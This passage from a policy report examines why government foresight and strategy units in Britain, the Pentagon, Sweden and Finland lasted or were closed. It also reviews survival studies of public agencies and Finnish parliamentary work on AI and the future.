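| Horizon Scanning Programme | 2013 to at least 2016 | About 2 central staff in early 2014 | Heywood | No announced end |
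| Foresight, later the futures team, Government Office for Science | 1994–present | About 20 in 2014 | Chief scientific adviser | Still working |
| AI Taskforce | 2026– | Not announced | Burnham | New |

Changes of prime minister only partly explain why these strategy units closed. The prime minister changed in 1974, 1976, 1979, 2007 and 2010 while one of the units was at work in the Cabinet Office, but a unit closed within a year only in 2010. The governing party also changed in 1974, 1979 and 2010, so even a change of party was followed by closure within a year in only one of three cases.

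Unwelcome reports do not explain much about why the units closed either. The Central Policy Review Staff infuriated the Foreign Office in 1977 with a review that proposed drastic changes to Britain's diplomatic service, but the unit lasted another six years. Rothschild gave a gloomy speech about the economy in 1973 that contradicted Heath's optimism, but he kept his job. Accounts of the Strategy Unit's end mention no offending report.

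Both units outlasted their founders. The Central Policy Review Staff continued after Heath and Rothschild left, and the Strategy Unit continued after Mulgan and then Blair left. Each closed under a prime minister who had never become its patron. Thatcher thought the Review Staff's work was poor, and Cameron had no questions for the Strategy Unit. Both prime ministers also had a separate Policy Unit that answered only to them and could absorb some of the staff.

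Governments usually closed units by reorganising them, since a prime minister can do this easily and without legislation. Reorganisations not intended as closures did much less damage. In the mergers of 2002 and 2014, some units lost their names but their work continued, as it did after the moves in Singapore.

The British arrangement therefore had a weakness that Singapore's lacks. The prime minister was the unit's most important reader and could also abolish it, so the unit lost both its audience and its protection when the prime minister lost interest. In Singapore, the permanent secretaries share both roles, and they seldom all change at once. This is only a plausible reading of the British record, which includes just two clear closures of large units.

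### Why the science-based work lasted

The Foresight programme began in 1994 as an attempt to guide research spending, and later turned to studies of large problems that cross departments, such as obesity. Since 2007 prime ministers have abolished or merged five ministries that in turn housed it or the Government Office for Science, the last of them in July 2026, and the programme has outlasted most of them. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official summary of the July reorganisation, does not mention the Government Office for Science. The Foresight team had updated the office's guide for policy makers, *Futures thinking and foresight* (2021), as recently as October 2025.

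Distance from power is one possible reason. New prime ministers start by rearranging the offices around them, and a science team in another building is easy to overlook. But the chief scientist of the Central Policy Review Staff was at the centre in 1983 and kept his post when his colleagues lost theirs, which suggests that function mattered at least as much as location. Every government needs scientific advice, especially in emergencies, and cannot easily get it from its political staff. Foresight has been a small part of an office that ministers need for other reasons.

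Foresight also served more than one department, so if the health minister lost interest, the environment minister might still want it. In written evidence to the MPs' inquiry, HM Government listed the effects of Foresight's reports. *Future Flooding* (2004) influenced a 20-year strategy on flood risk the following year and later the plan for the Thames Estuary. A 2007 report on obesity supplied the projections behind two public-health strategies, and a 2006 report on infectious diseases helped make the case for £55 million of investment in diagnostics. These are the government's claims about its own work, but it named the documents, so outsiders can check them.

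The committee believed that Foresight had relatively little impact on policy because of its distance from the centre, and it urged the government to move the whole Government Office for Science into the Cabinet Office. Heywood agreed that some of Foresight's reports were brilliant but had changed little. Letwin's example of a success, the Thames Barrier, began operating in 1982, more than a decade before the programme existed. Yet the Horizon Scanning Programme, which was in the Cabinet Office, had much less visible effect on policy than Foresight's flooding report did. Day's observation about departmental scanning may explain the difference, since a department responsible for a problem has both a reason to ask about it and the means to act on the answer. The committee's proposal would also have moved the government's most durable foresight team into the department where such teams tend to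 close.

### Does each prime minister need a new unit?

Some people who have worked at the centre think short-lived units are natural. The Institute for Government's obituary accepted that closing the Strategy Unit might make sense in the short term, since a government with a clear programme needs people to drive it, not a team developing a competing one. Redwood (2022), who ran Thatcher's Policy Unit and briefed her for all her main meetings, makes a related case in *What the Prime Minister can learn from Thatcher*. He credits a very small staff who talked to her often and knew her mind, an understanding nobody can inherit from a predecessor. The Policy Unit has lasted since 1974, and successive prime ministers have filled it with their own people.

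The best reply is in the same obituary, which argued that the hardest thing for a government is to renew itself in office, and that Cameron would miss the Strategy Unit when he came to try. Prime ministers want such a unit least when they have just won an election with a full manifesto, which is when Thatcher and Cameron both decided to abolish theirs. Rebuilding took fifteen years after 1983 and three after 2010, and the second replacement was far smaller. By January 2011 the chair of the public administration committee was complaining that government had lost the capacity to think strategically. The Future Governance Forum's *Into Power 02* (2024), a study of the Conservatives' return to office, concluded that abolishing the unit had "fewer positive consequences" than their other early changes.

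Advice on how to carry out a manifesto should probably change with the prime minister. Work on population ageing or flood risk has no reason to start again after an election, because those problems continue. The UK's strategy units did both kinds of work, and when a new prime minister didn't want the advice, the long-range analysis ended too. The Government Office for Science kept the two kinds of work separate, more by accident than design.

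The Institute for Government's commission (2024) found the centre of government incapable of meeting the country's challenges and said that it must become more strategic. But when Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, claimed that Downing Street could not think big, the institute replied with an article headed *A Downing Street think tank would not make No.10 strategic* (2026). It has been warmer about No.10 North, the branch of the prime minister's office that Burnham is opening in Manchester. Institute staff argue that physical distance could give officials room for long-term work, and that serving the prime minister's own priorities would give them authority. If the branch's authority does come from serving one prime minister's priorities, a successor with different priorities would have little reason to keep it.

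## Direct access to one leader

A foresight unit can have direct access to a leader without working in the leader's office, as long as its head can report to that leader without going through anyone else. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment reported directly to the secretary of defense for more than fifty years. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a defence budget of about $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it from 1973 to January 2015. James Baker succeeded him and stayed until March 2025, when Pete Hegseth, who had been secretary for less than two months, closed the office.

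### The terms of access

The office's charter was a Pentagon directive, which a secretary could rewrite. Under the 2009 version, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment*, the director reported directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary. He could obtain reports and information from the rest of the department and begin a study that nobody had requested if he judged it necessary. His direct access did not extend beyond the Pentagon's leaders, and he had to coordinate with the officials who handled the department's legislation and budget before talking to Congress.

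Who may change the work on its way up also matters. In most ministries, every office with an interest in a paper can comment on it and must approve it. An air force told that its new bomber will soon be obsolete is likely to ask for softer wording. Congress ruled out such changes to net assessment work in the defence act for fiscal 2015. Defense Daily reported that year that the act required the secretary to maintain an independent office for net assessment. Its head was to report "without intervening authority" and could send views to the secretary without any other official's approval.

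The charter did not fix how often the director and the secretary would meet. Requiring regular meetings would probably not have helped much, since a secretary can sit through a monthly briefing and ignore it. The *New York Times* reported that the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s for ideas about how to win wars quickly with precision weapons and better surveillance. Other secretaries had the same access to Marshall but used it less.

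### Candour and protection

Direct access mainly helps unwelcome findings reach the leader intact. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, an essay by Andrew Krepinevich (CNAS, 2025), gives China as an example. In the 1990s, most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international order. Marshall told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please," and his analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn that order.

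The office was right to warn about China, and it did so when few people in government wanted to hear it. It is harder to tell from this warning whether the office's judgement was good in general. An office that studies many possible threats over forty years will be right about some, and outsiders cannot count the misses because much of the work is classified.

Access also makes it easier to be candid, because a paper with few readers is much less likely to leak. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that some of the office's products went to only one or two people. The British Think Tank's 1982 spending paper, by contrast, went to the whole cabinet and leaked. The office also took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and some of it produced nothing tangible.

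Access should also protect a unit from rivals, because they cannot easily absorb an office that answers to their boss. In 2013, however, the threat came from the secretary of defense himself, Chuck Hagel, who announced that he would put the Office of Net Assessment beneath the under secretary for policy. Six former secretaries, including Robert Gates and Harold Brown, wrote to ask him to preserve it. According to Intelligence Community News' *Bill to require independent Office of Net Assessment in Pentagon introduced*, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress then proposed a bill guaranteeing the office its own budget and a direct line to the secretary. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015*, enacted in December 2014, included the direct reporting requirement. So the office owed its protection to former secretaries who had read its work and to legislators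 who valued it.

### The cost of a single reader

A leader who receives a unit's findings directly can also direct its work. Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, appointed Baker in May 2015. Carter's spokeswoman told Defense Daily that he wanted help thinking about the long-term consequences of near-term decisions, and that the office's work should be relevant to the present while still looking ahead. The request was reasonable and close to what Singapore's ministries ask of the Centre for Strategic Futures. But Randy Forbes, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on sea power, accused the Pentagon of confining the office to short-term threats instead of those 10, 15 or 20 years away. The new law could not settle the argument, because it kept other officials out of the exchange between director and secretary, and this dispute was over what the secretary himself wanted.

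Papers written for a single reader also get very little checking. Officials who review a paper on its way up may dilute it if it is good, but they may also catch it if it is bad. Anyone who wanted to know whether the Office of Net Assessment was doing good work had to rely on the secretary, who had little time to find out, or on people the office had trained or paid. This became a serious problem once the office had an enemy in the Senate.

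### The 2025 closure

On 7 February 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Hegseth to question whether the office was still necessary. He asked about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade. Hegseth signed the closure memo on 13 March. The memo reassigned the civilian staff to other posts, returned military staff to their services and ended all the office's contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

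The critics' best-documented complaint concerns contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general examined four studies that Stefan Halper wrote for the office between 2012 and 2016 for a total of about $1 million. According to Fox News (2025), the inspector general found that Halper had not properly documented his research. The office could not show that he had made the trips or met the people described in his contracts. The contracts paid a fixed price for an accepted study and did not require travel receipts, so the finding is stronger evidence of careless management than of worthless studies. If the office spent $10 million to $20 million a year over those five years, the four contracts made up 1% to 2% of its spending.

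The complaint that the office neglected its core duty is more serious. Fox News reported that it had produced no classified net assessments for years. Adam Lovinger, an analyst there, wrote to Baker in 2016 that people had called the contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level", and that one had been pasted together from a World Bank report. If Fox's report is right, the office was still funded but had stopped doing its main job. Outsiders cannot check, because the assessments in question would be secret. Other critics objected that the office too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that complaint is weaker because many other people in the Pentagon were working on them.

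Politics also played some part. Halper was an FBI informant who had been in contact with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Grassley had spent years asking whether public money had paid for those contacts. The day after the closure, a Pentagon social media account linked the office to what it called the "Russian collusion hoax". *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, cites that post as evidence that the closure was at least partly political. It also argues that dispersing the staff destroyed a team of independent thinkers and that analysts elsewhere would be tempted to write what the president wanted.

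American defenders mostly argued from the office's history. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the period looked a lot like the Cold War, which the office had helped senior leaders navigate. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the closure "shortsighted". Some defenders were close to the office. Krepinevich once worked there and used to head the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank Mahnken now leads. Breaking Defense expected the cancelled contracts to affect several Washington think tanks.

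The defenders' examples come mainly from the Cold War, the 1990s and the years when the office was developing ideas for a war with China, while the critics' come mostly from 2012 onwards. The office may have been excellent and then declined, but Marshall's departure cannot be the only cause, because Halper's contracts began while Marshall was still director. Even if the critics are right, Hegseth could have replaced the director and tightened the contracts with much less damage to the function. Neither the bipartisan group that had defended the office in 2014 nor the law it had helped to pass prevented the closure. In the same year Hegseth also ordered cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which lost some 74% of its staff, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

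### What came back

Hegseth later restored the office in some form. *Office of Net Assessment*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that reproduces an encyclopedia entry, states that the office returned with a reduced budget but gives no figure. The entry cites a *Washington Post* report of 24 October 2025 whose headline described the office as restored and downgraded. That puts the restoration about seven months after the closure, though the memo had allowed only 30 days for a plan.

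Official records are consistent with a downgrade but do not confirm it. The Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials since 1947, updated in June 2026, records that Hegseth disestablished both the office and the director's post "by administrative action", and it includes no director after Baker. The entry is in a part of the list that covers abolished posts and posts that have lost rank, so a smaller office under a more junior head could exist without appearing there. The director's standing as a principal adviser to the secretary, which was the point of the original design, seems to be gone. Hegseth had also reassigned the staff and ended the contracts, so even if something with the office's name is at work today, it is not a full continuation of the old office.

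### Sweden's minister for the future

A seat in cabinet gives even more direct access. In October 2014 Sweden's new prime minister, Stefan Löfven, made Kristina Persson minister for strategic development and Nordic cooperation, and the press called her the minister for the future. She worked from the prime minister's office and set up groups to study the future of work, the transition to a greener economy and international cooperation. As a cabinet member, she could give her views to her colleagues directly, without anyone editing them first.

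Löfven dropped her in a reshuffle in May 2016 and appointed no successor for the future, but he gave Nordic cooperation to Margot Wallström, who was already foreign minister. This was probably because the other Nordic governments each have a minister for cooperation and expect to deal with a Swedish one, while no institution in Stockholm or abroad depended on there being a minister for the future. The post disappeared even though Löfven remained prime minister until 2021.

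Posts tied to one person can disappear just as quickly inside a large bureaucracy. The Pentagon created the post of assistant secretary for policy and plans in July 1993 and abolished it the following March, when its only holder, Graham Allison, left.

### When access outlives the leader

Marshall's access lasted through twelve secretaries of defense and five changes of party in the White House, far longer than any of Britain's strategy units kept theirs. Part of the reason is that the charter attached the access to the post, whereas Persson's access came with her appointment and ended with it. Marshall's access continued unless a new secretary removed it, and the office was cheap enough to leave alone. The department reissued the charter in 2001, 2009 and 2020, and the 2020 version, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020), also reflected the 2014 act.

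A formal reporting line to the leader is not enough, though. Rumsfeld created an Office of Force Transformation in 2001 to help remake the armed forces, and its director reported straight to him. The Pentagon closed the office in October 2006, while Rumsfeld was still secretary, and divided its work between two under secretaries. The office had been tied to one secretary's programme. Marshall's office studied how American forces compare with those of rivals, a question every secretary has, and over the years it built up a group of former secretaries willing to defend it.

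The office also had one director for 41 years. He could explain to each new secretary what the last one had found useful, and his reputation made him awkward to remove. His long tenure helped the office, but no government can plan for one like it. His successor had the charter and the budget but not the relationships, and ten years after the director left, a secretary who had no history with the office closed it by memo.

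The office would have benefited from more readers. If it had sent the armed services committees a classified list of its assessments each year, it would have answered Grassley's question about its output before he asked, and legislators would have known whether the office they were defending was doing its work or only had a good reputation. Its papers would have been somewhat less candid, though, because it is harder to write bluntly when Congress can ask to see the result.

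## A home in parliament: Finland's Committee for the Future

The Committee for the Future belongs to parliament, so no Finnish minister can close it by memo, as Pete Hegseth could close the Office of Net Assessment, which belonged to his department. Since 1993 the committee has worked through eight general elections and ten changes of prime minister, a much harder test than Singapore's planners have faced.

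### From temporary to permanent

In 1993 the Finnish government sent parliament a report on the country's long-term options, and parliament appointed a special committee to reply to it. Finland was in a severe recession and had just lost much of its trade with the collapsed Soviet Union, so MPs had good reason to wonder what other major changes they had failed to anticipate.

The committee's members disagreed early on about what to study. Koskimaa and Raunio's *Encouraging a longer time horizon* reports that the first chair, Eero Paloheimo, put the environment first, while Martti Tiuri, who chaired the committee from 1996 to 2003, preferred technology. Others doubted that parliament needed such a committee at all. Tiuri recalled that MPs with legal training were especially hostile because they thought parliament should only make laws.

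In December 1999, while adapting its rules to a new constitution, parliament decided whether to make the Committee for the Future permanent. The Constitutional Law Committee voted against doing so, but the full chamber approved it by 96 votes to 73. More than two-fifths of those voting wanted the committee to remain temporary or disappear.

The committee has 17 members, and its counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. Most Finnish committees follow one ministry and spend their time on its bills, but this one responds to the government's long-term report, assesses new technologies and chooses many of its own subjects. These have included unlikely but drastic events ("black swans"), genetic engineering and an experiment in crowdsourcing a law on off-road traffic.

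Parties hold committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in parliament. Sixteen members from eight parties took part in the committee's latest major decision, in April 2026. Half were from governing parties and half from the opposition, and the chair and her deputy were both from the opposition. The Christian Democrats, a small member of the governing coalition, were the only established party with no member taking part.

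### What is law and what is custom

The committee's main work follows a cycle that runs once each four-year term. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates a Government Report on the Future, and the government submits it to parliament. The committee takes evidence, invites comments from other committees and drafts a reply, which usually includes a list of demands. Parliament votes on the reply, and the government later reports what it has done about the demands.

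| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The committee exists | Parliament's rules of procedure, which MPs can change but ministers cannot |
| The government submits a Report on the Future each term | Custom and parliament's own resolutions. The constitution allows the government to submit reports, but no statute appears to require this one |
| The committee drafts the reply | Parliament's practice of sending the report to this committee |
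| Parliament makes demands of the government | A vote in the chamber, which carries political weight but which no court would enforce |
| The government reports on what it did | The constitution, which requires a yearly account of measures taken in response to parliament's decisions |

The law protects the committee and requires ministers to account for what they did, but the report that starts each cycle is voluntary. Ministers have kept up the custom for three decades, though not always in a way that was very useful to parliament.

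The previous cycle shows how this can go wrong without bad intent. Officials began work in April 2020 and had four scenarios by early 2021. They revised the report three times in 2022, first because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and again after Finland applied to join NATO. Both parts reached parliament in January 2023, less than three months before an election. The Committee for the Future replied in *Statsrådets framtidsredogörelse, del 1 och 2* that this had put parliament in an unreasonable position and prevented an open discussion with the government. It conceded that the ministries' joint foresight had helped in dealing with the pandemic and the war. The report's 90 recommendations were hard to use because officials had sorted them by scenario, so readers could not tell which to follow without knowing which future was coming.

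### The current cycle

The government has produced its report in two parts since parliament asked for that format in 2018. The first part surveys the world and the second examines one theme in depth. The Finnish Government's *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1* (2025), published in September 2025, is the first part for the current term. Officials from all the ministries wrote it together. It is 169 pages long and covers the period to 2045.

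The officials started with 26 forces changing Finland's surroundings and picked 14 that were both important and very uncertain, such as the United States, Russia, migration and the global economy. For each they described four paths. Russia, for example, might democratise, turn fascist, break into strong regions or stay much as it is under Putin. They then combined paths that could plausibly occur together into four scenarios: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of blocs and a collapsing world. Separately, they listed steps Finland should take in every scenario, which corrected the main fault of the earlier recommendations. The government also held 40 discussions with citizens, many of them young.

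AI comes under "technological disruption", whose four paths range from techno-optimism to rule by technological dynasties, and is not listed separately among the 14 uncertainties. This may be reasonable for a report that covers everything from the Arctic to family life, but the report is also the government's main long-range document.

Parliament invited 16 other committees to comment on the report, and seven did. The Committee for the Future heard 58 witnesses in two rounds. In the first, in the autumn of 2025, it asked about the quality of the report. For the second, in the spring, it chose seven themes, including the threats and opportunities of AI. It held hearings on the AI theme on 25 and 27 February 2026.

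The result was the Committee for the Future's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026), 39 pages of evidence and conclusions. Its section on AI begins with manipulation. Witnesses described deepfakes, masses of empty machine-written text that make useful information harder to find, and models of group behaviour that would let a campaign automate its messages and target particular people. They cited research in which short conversations with a polite chatbot persuaded some voters to change candidate.

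Other witnesses discussed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. One described a scenario for 2035 in which business and government rely on long chains of AI services from a few suppliers, so one supplier's fault could spread through hundreds of processes at once. In the same scenario, systems that write and improve their own code compete with similar systems built to attack them. The witness thought that AI would keep developing, and that the main uncertainty was whether the change would be orderly or would leave some countries and firms permanently behind.

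The committee also asked about jobs. A witness reported that early-career employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16%. Researchers had found no such effect in Finland or Denmark, the witness said, possibly because firms there were slower to adopt AI. The witness worried that young people would lose the routine work through which they have traditionally learned a trade.

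Members concluded that AI's capabilities were changing month by month and that new problems would soon replace many of today's. They expected unprecedented productivity growth and risks to social peace, and thought geopolitical rivalry would make international agreements hard to reach. This summary is sensible for non-specialists, but it does not assess where advanced AI is heading. The committee did not estimate how likely the self-improving systems in the scenario were, or what Finland should do if they arrived early. None of its listed witnesses worked for a company that builds the most capable models.

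On 27 May 2026 Finland's parliament made eight demands of the government, all taken from the committee's draft (Parliament of Finland, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa*, 2026). The third is to improve preparedness for the changes AI will bring and, more generally, the ability to withstand uncertainty and constant crises. Almost any measure would satisfy this demand, so in a year's time nobody will be able to show that the government ignored it.

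The first demand, which is much more precise, is that the government reverse the order of the two parts. It would finish the broad scenarios about a year before an election and the report on a single theme early in the next term. Parties could then use the scenarios in their manifestos and coalition talks, and a new government could choose the theme and still have time to act on the report. In the present term the thematic report was due by the end of the spring session of 2026, less than a year before the next election.

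### Does it lengthen parliament's horizon?

In 2020, Koskimaa and Raunio used parliamentary documents and anonymous interviews with members of Finland's political elite to examine whether the committee had become an established part of parliament and the wider administration, and what effect it had on long-term policy. These are good sources on whether the committee was established, because people who work in an institution know whether colleagues take it seriously. They are weaker on its policy effect, because documents record only what the committee recommended and people's memories of influence are unreliable.

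The committee has influenced the report. Parliament asked for it to come in two parts, and it did. Parliament also asked for continuous foresight shared by the ministries, and officials organised their work on the 2025 report that way. After Parliament complained of lateness in 2023, the next report arrived more than eighteen months before the election. Finnish ministries now routinely prepare a document that many governments would find embarrassing to prepare at all. This fits Cox and her colleagues' finding elsewhere that foresight changes how governments work more than it changes their policies.

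Evidence that the committee changes policy is thinner, and its work on AI is a good example. Its members have assessed technologies systematically since 2013, when they ranked open data and big data as the most important of 100 candidates. Neural networks and deep learning ranked first in 2018. *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), which the committee published eight months before ChatGPT's release, includes a written conversation that the committee held at a meeting with two characters created in GPT-3, an early large language model. Probably few other legislatures had tried the technology by then. Yet when parliament considered the government's report in early 2023, its communications committee found that ministries had not adequately analysed how AI would affect education, work or power politics. Officials had built their scenarios before the Committee for the Future's AI report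 appeared, which partly excuses them, but they updated the scenarios three times in 2022.

The best evidence that the committee influences policy concerns future generations. The second part of the previous report examined how lawmakers could consider people not yet born. In a 2024 statement on a government bill, the committee suggested considering a law to protect their welfare. An expert group at the education ministry then proposed a "generational responsibility act", and in May 2026 parliament demanded that the government promote it. Each of these steps is on record, which is more than Singapore's centre has been able to show publicly for most of its projects. But the act is still not law, and the expert group might have proposed it without the committee.

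The committee's reach within parliament is limited. Nine of the 16 committees it could have heard from in 2026 sent nothing, including the finance committee, which has the most influence over what the state does. Several ministries told members that foresight was not systematically tied to budgets. The Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs, wanted Finland to use the report more systematically when setting its EU goals.

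Attendance is also uneven. Only seven members answered the roll call at one meeting on the report in February 2026, and eight at the next (Committee for the Future, 2026). Both numbers are below the two-thirds that a Finnish committee needs to take decisions, though it can hear witnesses without a quorum. Some members arrived late, and two meetings are a small sample. Still, low attendance is what one would expect from a committee that rarely handles bills, since members who miss a hearing about the distant future don't miss a vote that matters to their constituents this year.

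### Copies

Other parliaments have found the model attractive. Scotland's parliament set up its Futures Forum in 2005, strongly inspired by the Finnish committee, but as a think tank that brings outside experts together with members of the Scottish Parliament. The German Bundestag has appointed an advisory council on sustainable development since 2004. Koskimaa and Raunio consider the Scottish forum the most similar body but still call the Finnish committee unique. Legislatures in Chile, Lithuania and other countries have since created their own futures committees, and the Finnish parliament hosted the first world summit of such committees in October 2022. In 2024 the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees, proposed a committee for the future at Westminster.

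A legislature can easily copy the committee's name and membership, but the Finnish cycle also needs a government willing to write a long report every term and ministries with staff able to do it. The Finnish committee can draw on universities, public research institutes and foresight networks across the ministries. A futures committee with no government report to respond to has to find another way to get ministers to listen.

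### Are low stakes the price?

The committee has probably lasted because many MPs have a stake in it and few have reason to attack it. Government and opposition members sit on it in similar numbers, and it does not take bills away from other committees. It is also cheap, with two officials listed as its secretaries for the 2026 report. One of them, Maria Höyssä, also co-wrote *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), the committee's new survey of 100 technologies, which was produced with AI assistance.

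A foresight unit can be closed even if it belongs to the legislature, as the US Office of Technology Assessment was. That office produced detailed studies of current policy questions, and members of Congress who disliked its findings had a motive to close it. The Finnish committee seldom gives anyone such a motive. Members from both sides signed a demand for a new law on the rights of future generations, and the committee's 2026 report carries no dissenting opinion. They may all have wanted the law, or they may have assumed that the demand would not bind anyone.

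The government's report avoids conflict in a similar way, by presenting its scenarios only as possibilities. This lets ministers tolerate descriptions of an "American nightmare" and a fascist Russia, which diplomats would normally prefer to keep out of an official publication. Experts told the committee that the lack of probabilities made it hard to set priorities, and the committee repeated their request for them in the plenary debate. Putting the chance of a fascist Russia at 30%, for example, would make the report much more useful but would also anger Russia much more.

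The committee may not have needed low stakes to survive, though. It won its permanent place in a vote despite open opposition from a large minority of MPs, and it hasn't faced a serious fight since, so nobody knows whether it would lose one. Parliament's new timetable may test this. If the scenarios appear a year before each election and parties have to say how they would respond, the committee will be handling material that matters to the people who decide its future. Some of those people will dislike what they read and will have the votes to change the rules.

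## What a statute protects and what it does not

The Office of Net Assessment depended on a charter that any secretary of defense could rewrite, and its only basis in law was a short clause in a defence act. A body with its own founding law is harder to abolish, because a minister has to persuade a majority to repeal that law in public, but governments have stopped several such bodies from working without repealing anything.

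### What a founding law can fix

| What the law can fix | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The body's existence | A minister closing it by memo | Giving it no money |
| Its functions | A minister taking its work away | Dropping every task the law does not list |
| How its head gets and loses the job | Dismissal for an unwelcome report | Leaving the post empty when the term ends |
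| Publication of its reports | Ministers shelving them | Publishing where few people will look |
| Access to information | Ministries refusing to hand over data | Cutting the staff who would ask for it |

A law can also place duties on other people, as the UK's climate legislation does by obliging ministers to answer the Climate Change Committee.

Most legislatures vote money every year, in bills separate from the laws that create public bodies, so a body can lose its budget while its law stays in force. Mergers are harder to prevent. A government can move a body's functions into a larger organisation without changing its remit, and still leave it without its own head or control of its staff.

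### How long public bodies live

Political scientists have measured the effect of a founding statute by following large numbers of public bodies until they close, mostly using the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that a body that has lasted until now will close this year. In the model, it equals *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*), where *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline risk that can change with age, *x* is a feature such as a founding statute, and *β* is the estimated effect of that feature. If exp(*β*) is 0.5, bodies with the feature are half as likely to close in a given year as otherwise similar bodies without it.

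Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. About three in five had ended by the close of 1997. He counted an agency as ended even if some of its staff and functions carried on under another name, so many of these endings were reorganisations. Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those the executive had created on its own authority (*β* was about −0.7). If the yearly risk were 4% for agencies the executive created, for example, 44% of them would last twenty years. At half that risk, 67% of the statutory agencies would.

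Lewis gives two reasons for the difference. Ending a statutory agency requires legislation, and such agencies more easily win supporters on the congressional committees that oversee and fund them. But Congress may also tend to legislate for agencies that many people already want, so part of the difference may come from that support rather than from the statute. Lewis controlled for size and for whether an agency was temporary, but not for how popular it was when it began.

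The yearly risk was also about two-thirds higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. It more than tripled when control of both the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other.

Two later studies by Arjen Boin and others tested the effect of a founding law on different sets of American bodies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, looked at 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those with a founding law had lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23. But the law made no statistically significant difference once the researchers allowed for other features of each body and for the politics and economy of the time. This is weaker evidence against Lewis than it looks, because with so few bodies the 95% range around the main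 estimate runs from halving the risk to more than doubling it, which just includes Lewis's figure.

The New Deal study also found that the effect of some protections changes as a body ages. Having a board instead of a single head raised a body's risk for about the first six years and lowered it afterwards. Giving a new office a board to shield it from politics may therefore increase its risk in its early years.

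Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, studied 142 independent agencies, those outside the cabinet departments, between 1933 and 2011. Just over half no longer existed by the end of that period. The researchers ranked the founding instruments in four steps, from an act of Congress down through a reorganisation plan and an executive order to a departmental order. Each step down raised an agency's yearly risk of ending by about 57%. Agencies founded by executive order, two steps below an act, therefore ran nearly two and a half times the risk of those founded by an act, slightly more than Lewis found. Agencies with a sunset clause, which ends an agency on a set date or when its task is done, also ran more than twice the risk of those without one.

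Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, applied a Cox model to 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. The median age at which a body ended was ten years. They compared legal forms, not founding instruments. Non-ministerial departments, which legislation sets up, and executive public bodies, which have their own legal personality, lived longer than other types. So did bodies meant to make the government's regulatory promises believable. Investors trust an independent regulator partly because of its record, and a government that closes one loses some of that trust. The researchers had expected a change of governing party to raise the risk of closure, but it did not. Their model was only moderately accurate and would pick the longer-lived of two bodies about 68% of the time.

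Ministers can close executive agencies, the delivery units inside British ministries, without passing a law. Between 1989 and 2012 they tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of press coverage. This result also comes from a survival model. Agencies that missed their targets were at no greater risk than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Legal form may explain part of the difference from Greasley and Hanretty's result, since some of the bodies they studied had a founding law. But others had none, and the two sets of bodies also do very different work.

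### Small advisory bodies

These results apply only partly to foresight units. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, although his data include the Office of Technology Assessment. Boin and colleagues excluded councils made up entirely of officials from other organisations.

British evidence suggests that advisory bodies are much easier to close than other public bodies. In October 2010 the coalition government, which was about to disband the Strategy Unit, announced a list of public bodies to abolish or merge. O'Leary (2015) found that advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on it. They seldom have a separate budget and often have few staff, so closing them is quick and annoys few people.

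Small size is a separate risk. In the 2016 American study, agencies in the bottom quarter by budget had about three times the yearly risk of ending that the rest had. If the effects multiply, as the model assumes, a small agency created by act of Congress was still about 30% more likely to end in a given year than a larger one created by executive order. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) found a similar pattern among 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014, with secretariat size the only significant predictor of which ones died. A founding law would probably help a foresight unit with ten staff, but it is unlikely to offset the risk of being that small.

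### No money, no successor, no separate office

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its committees independent analysis of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. Committees requested the studies, so most studies had readers waiting. Some Republicans disliked the office's work, notably its sceptical studies of missile defence in the 1980s.

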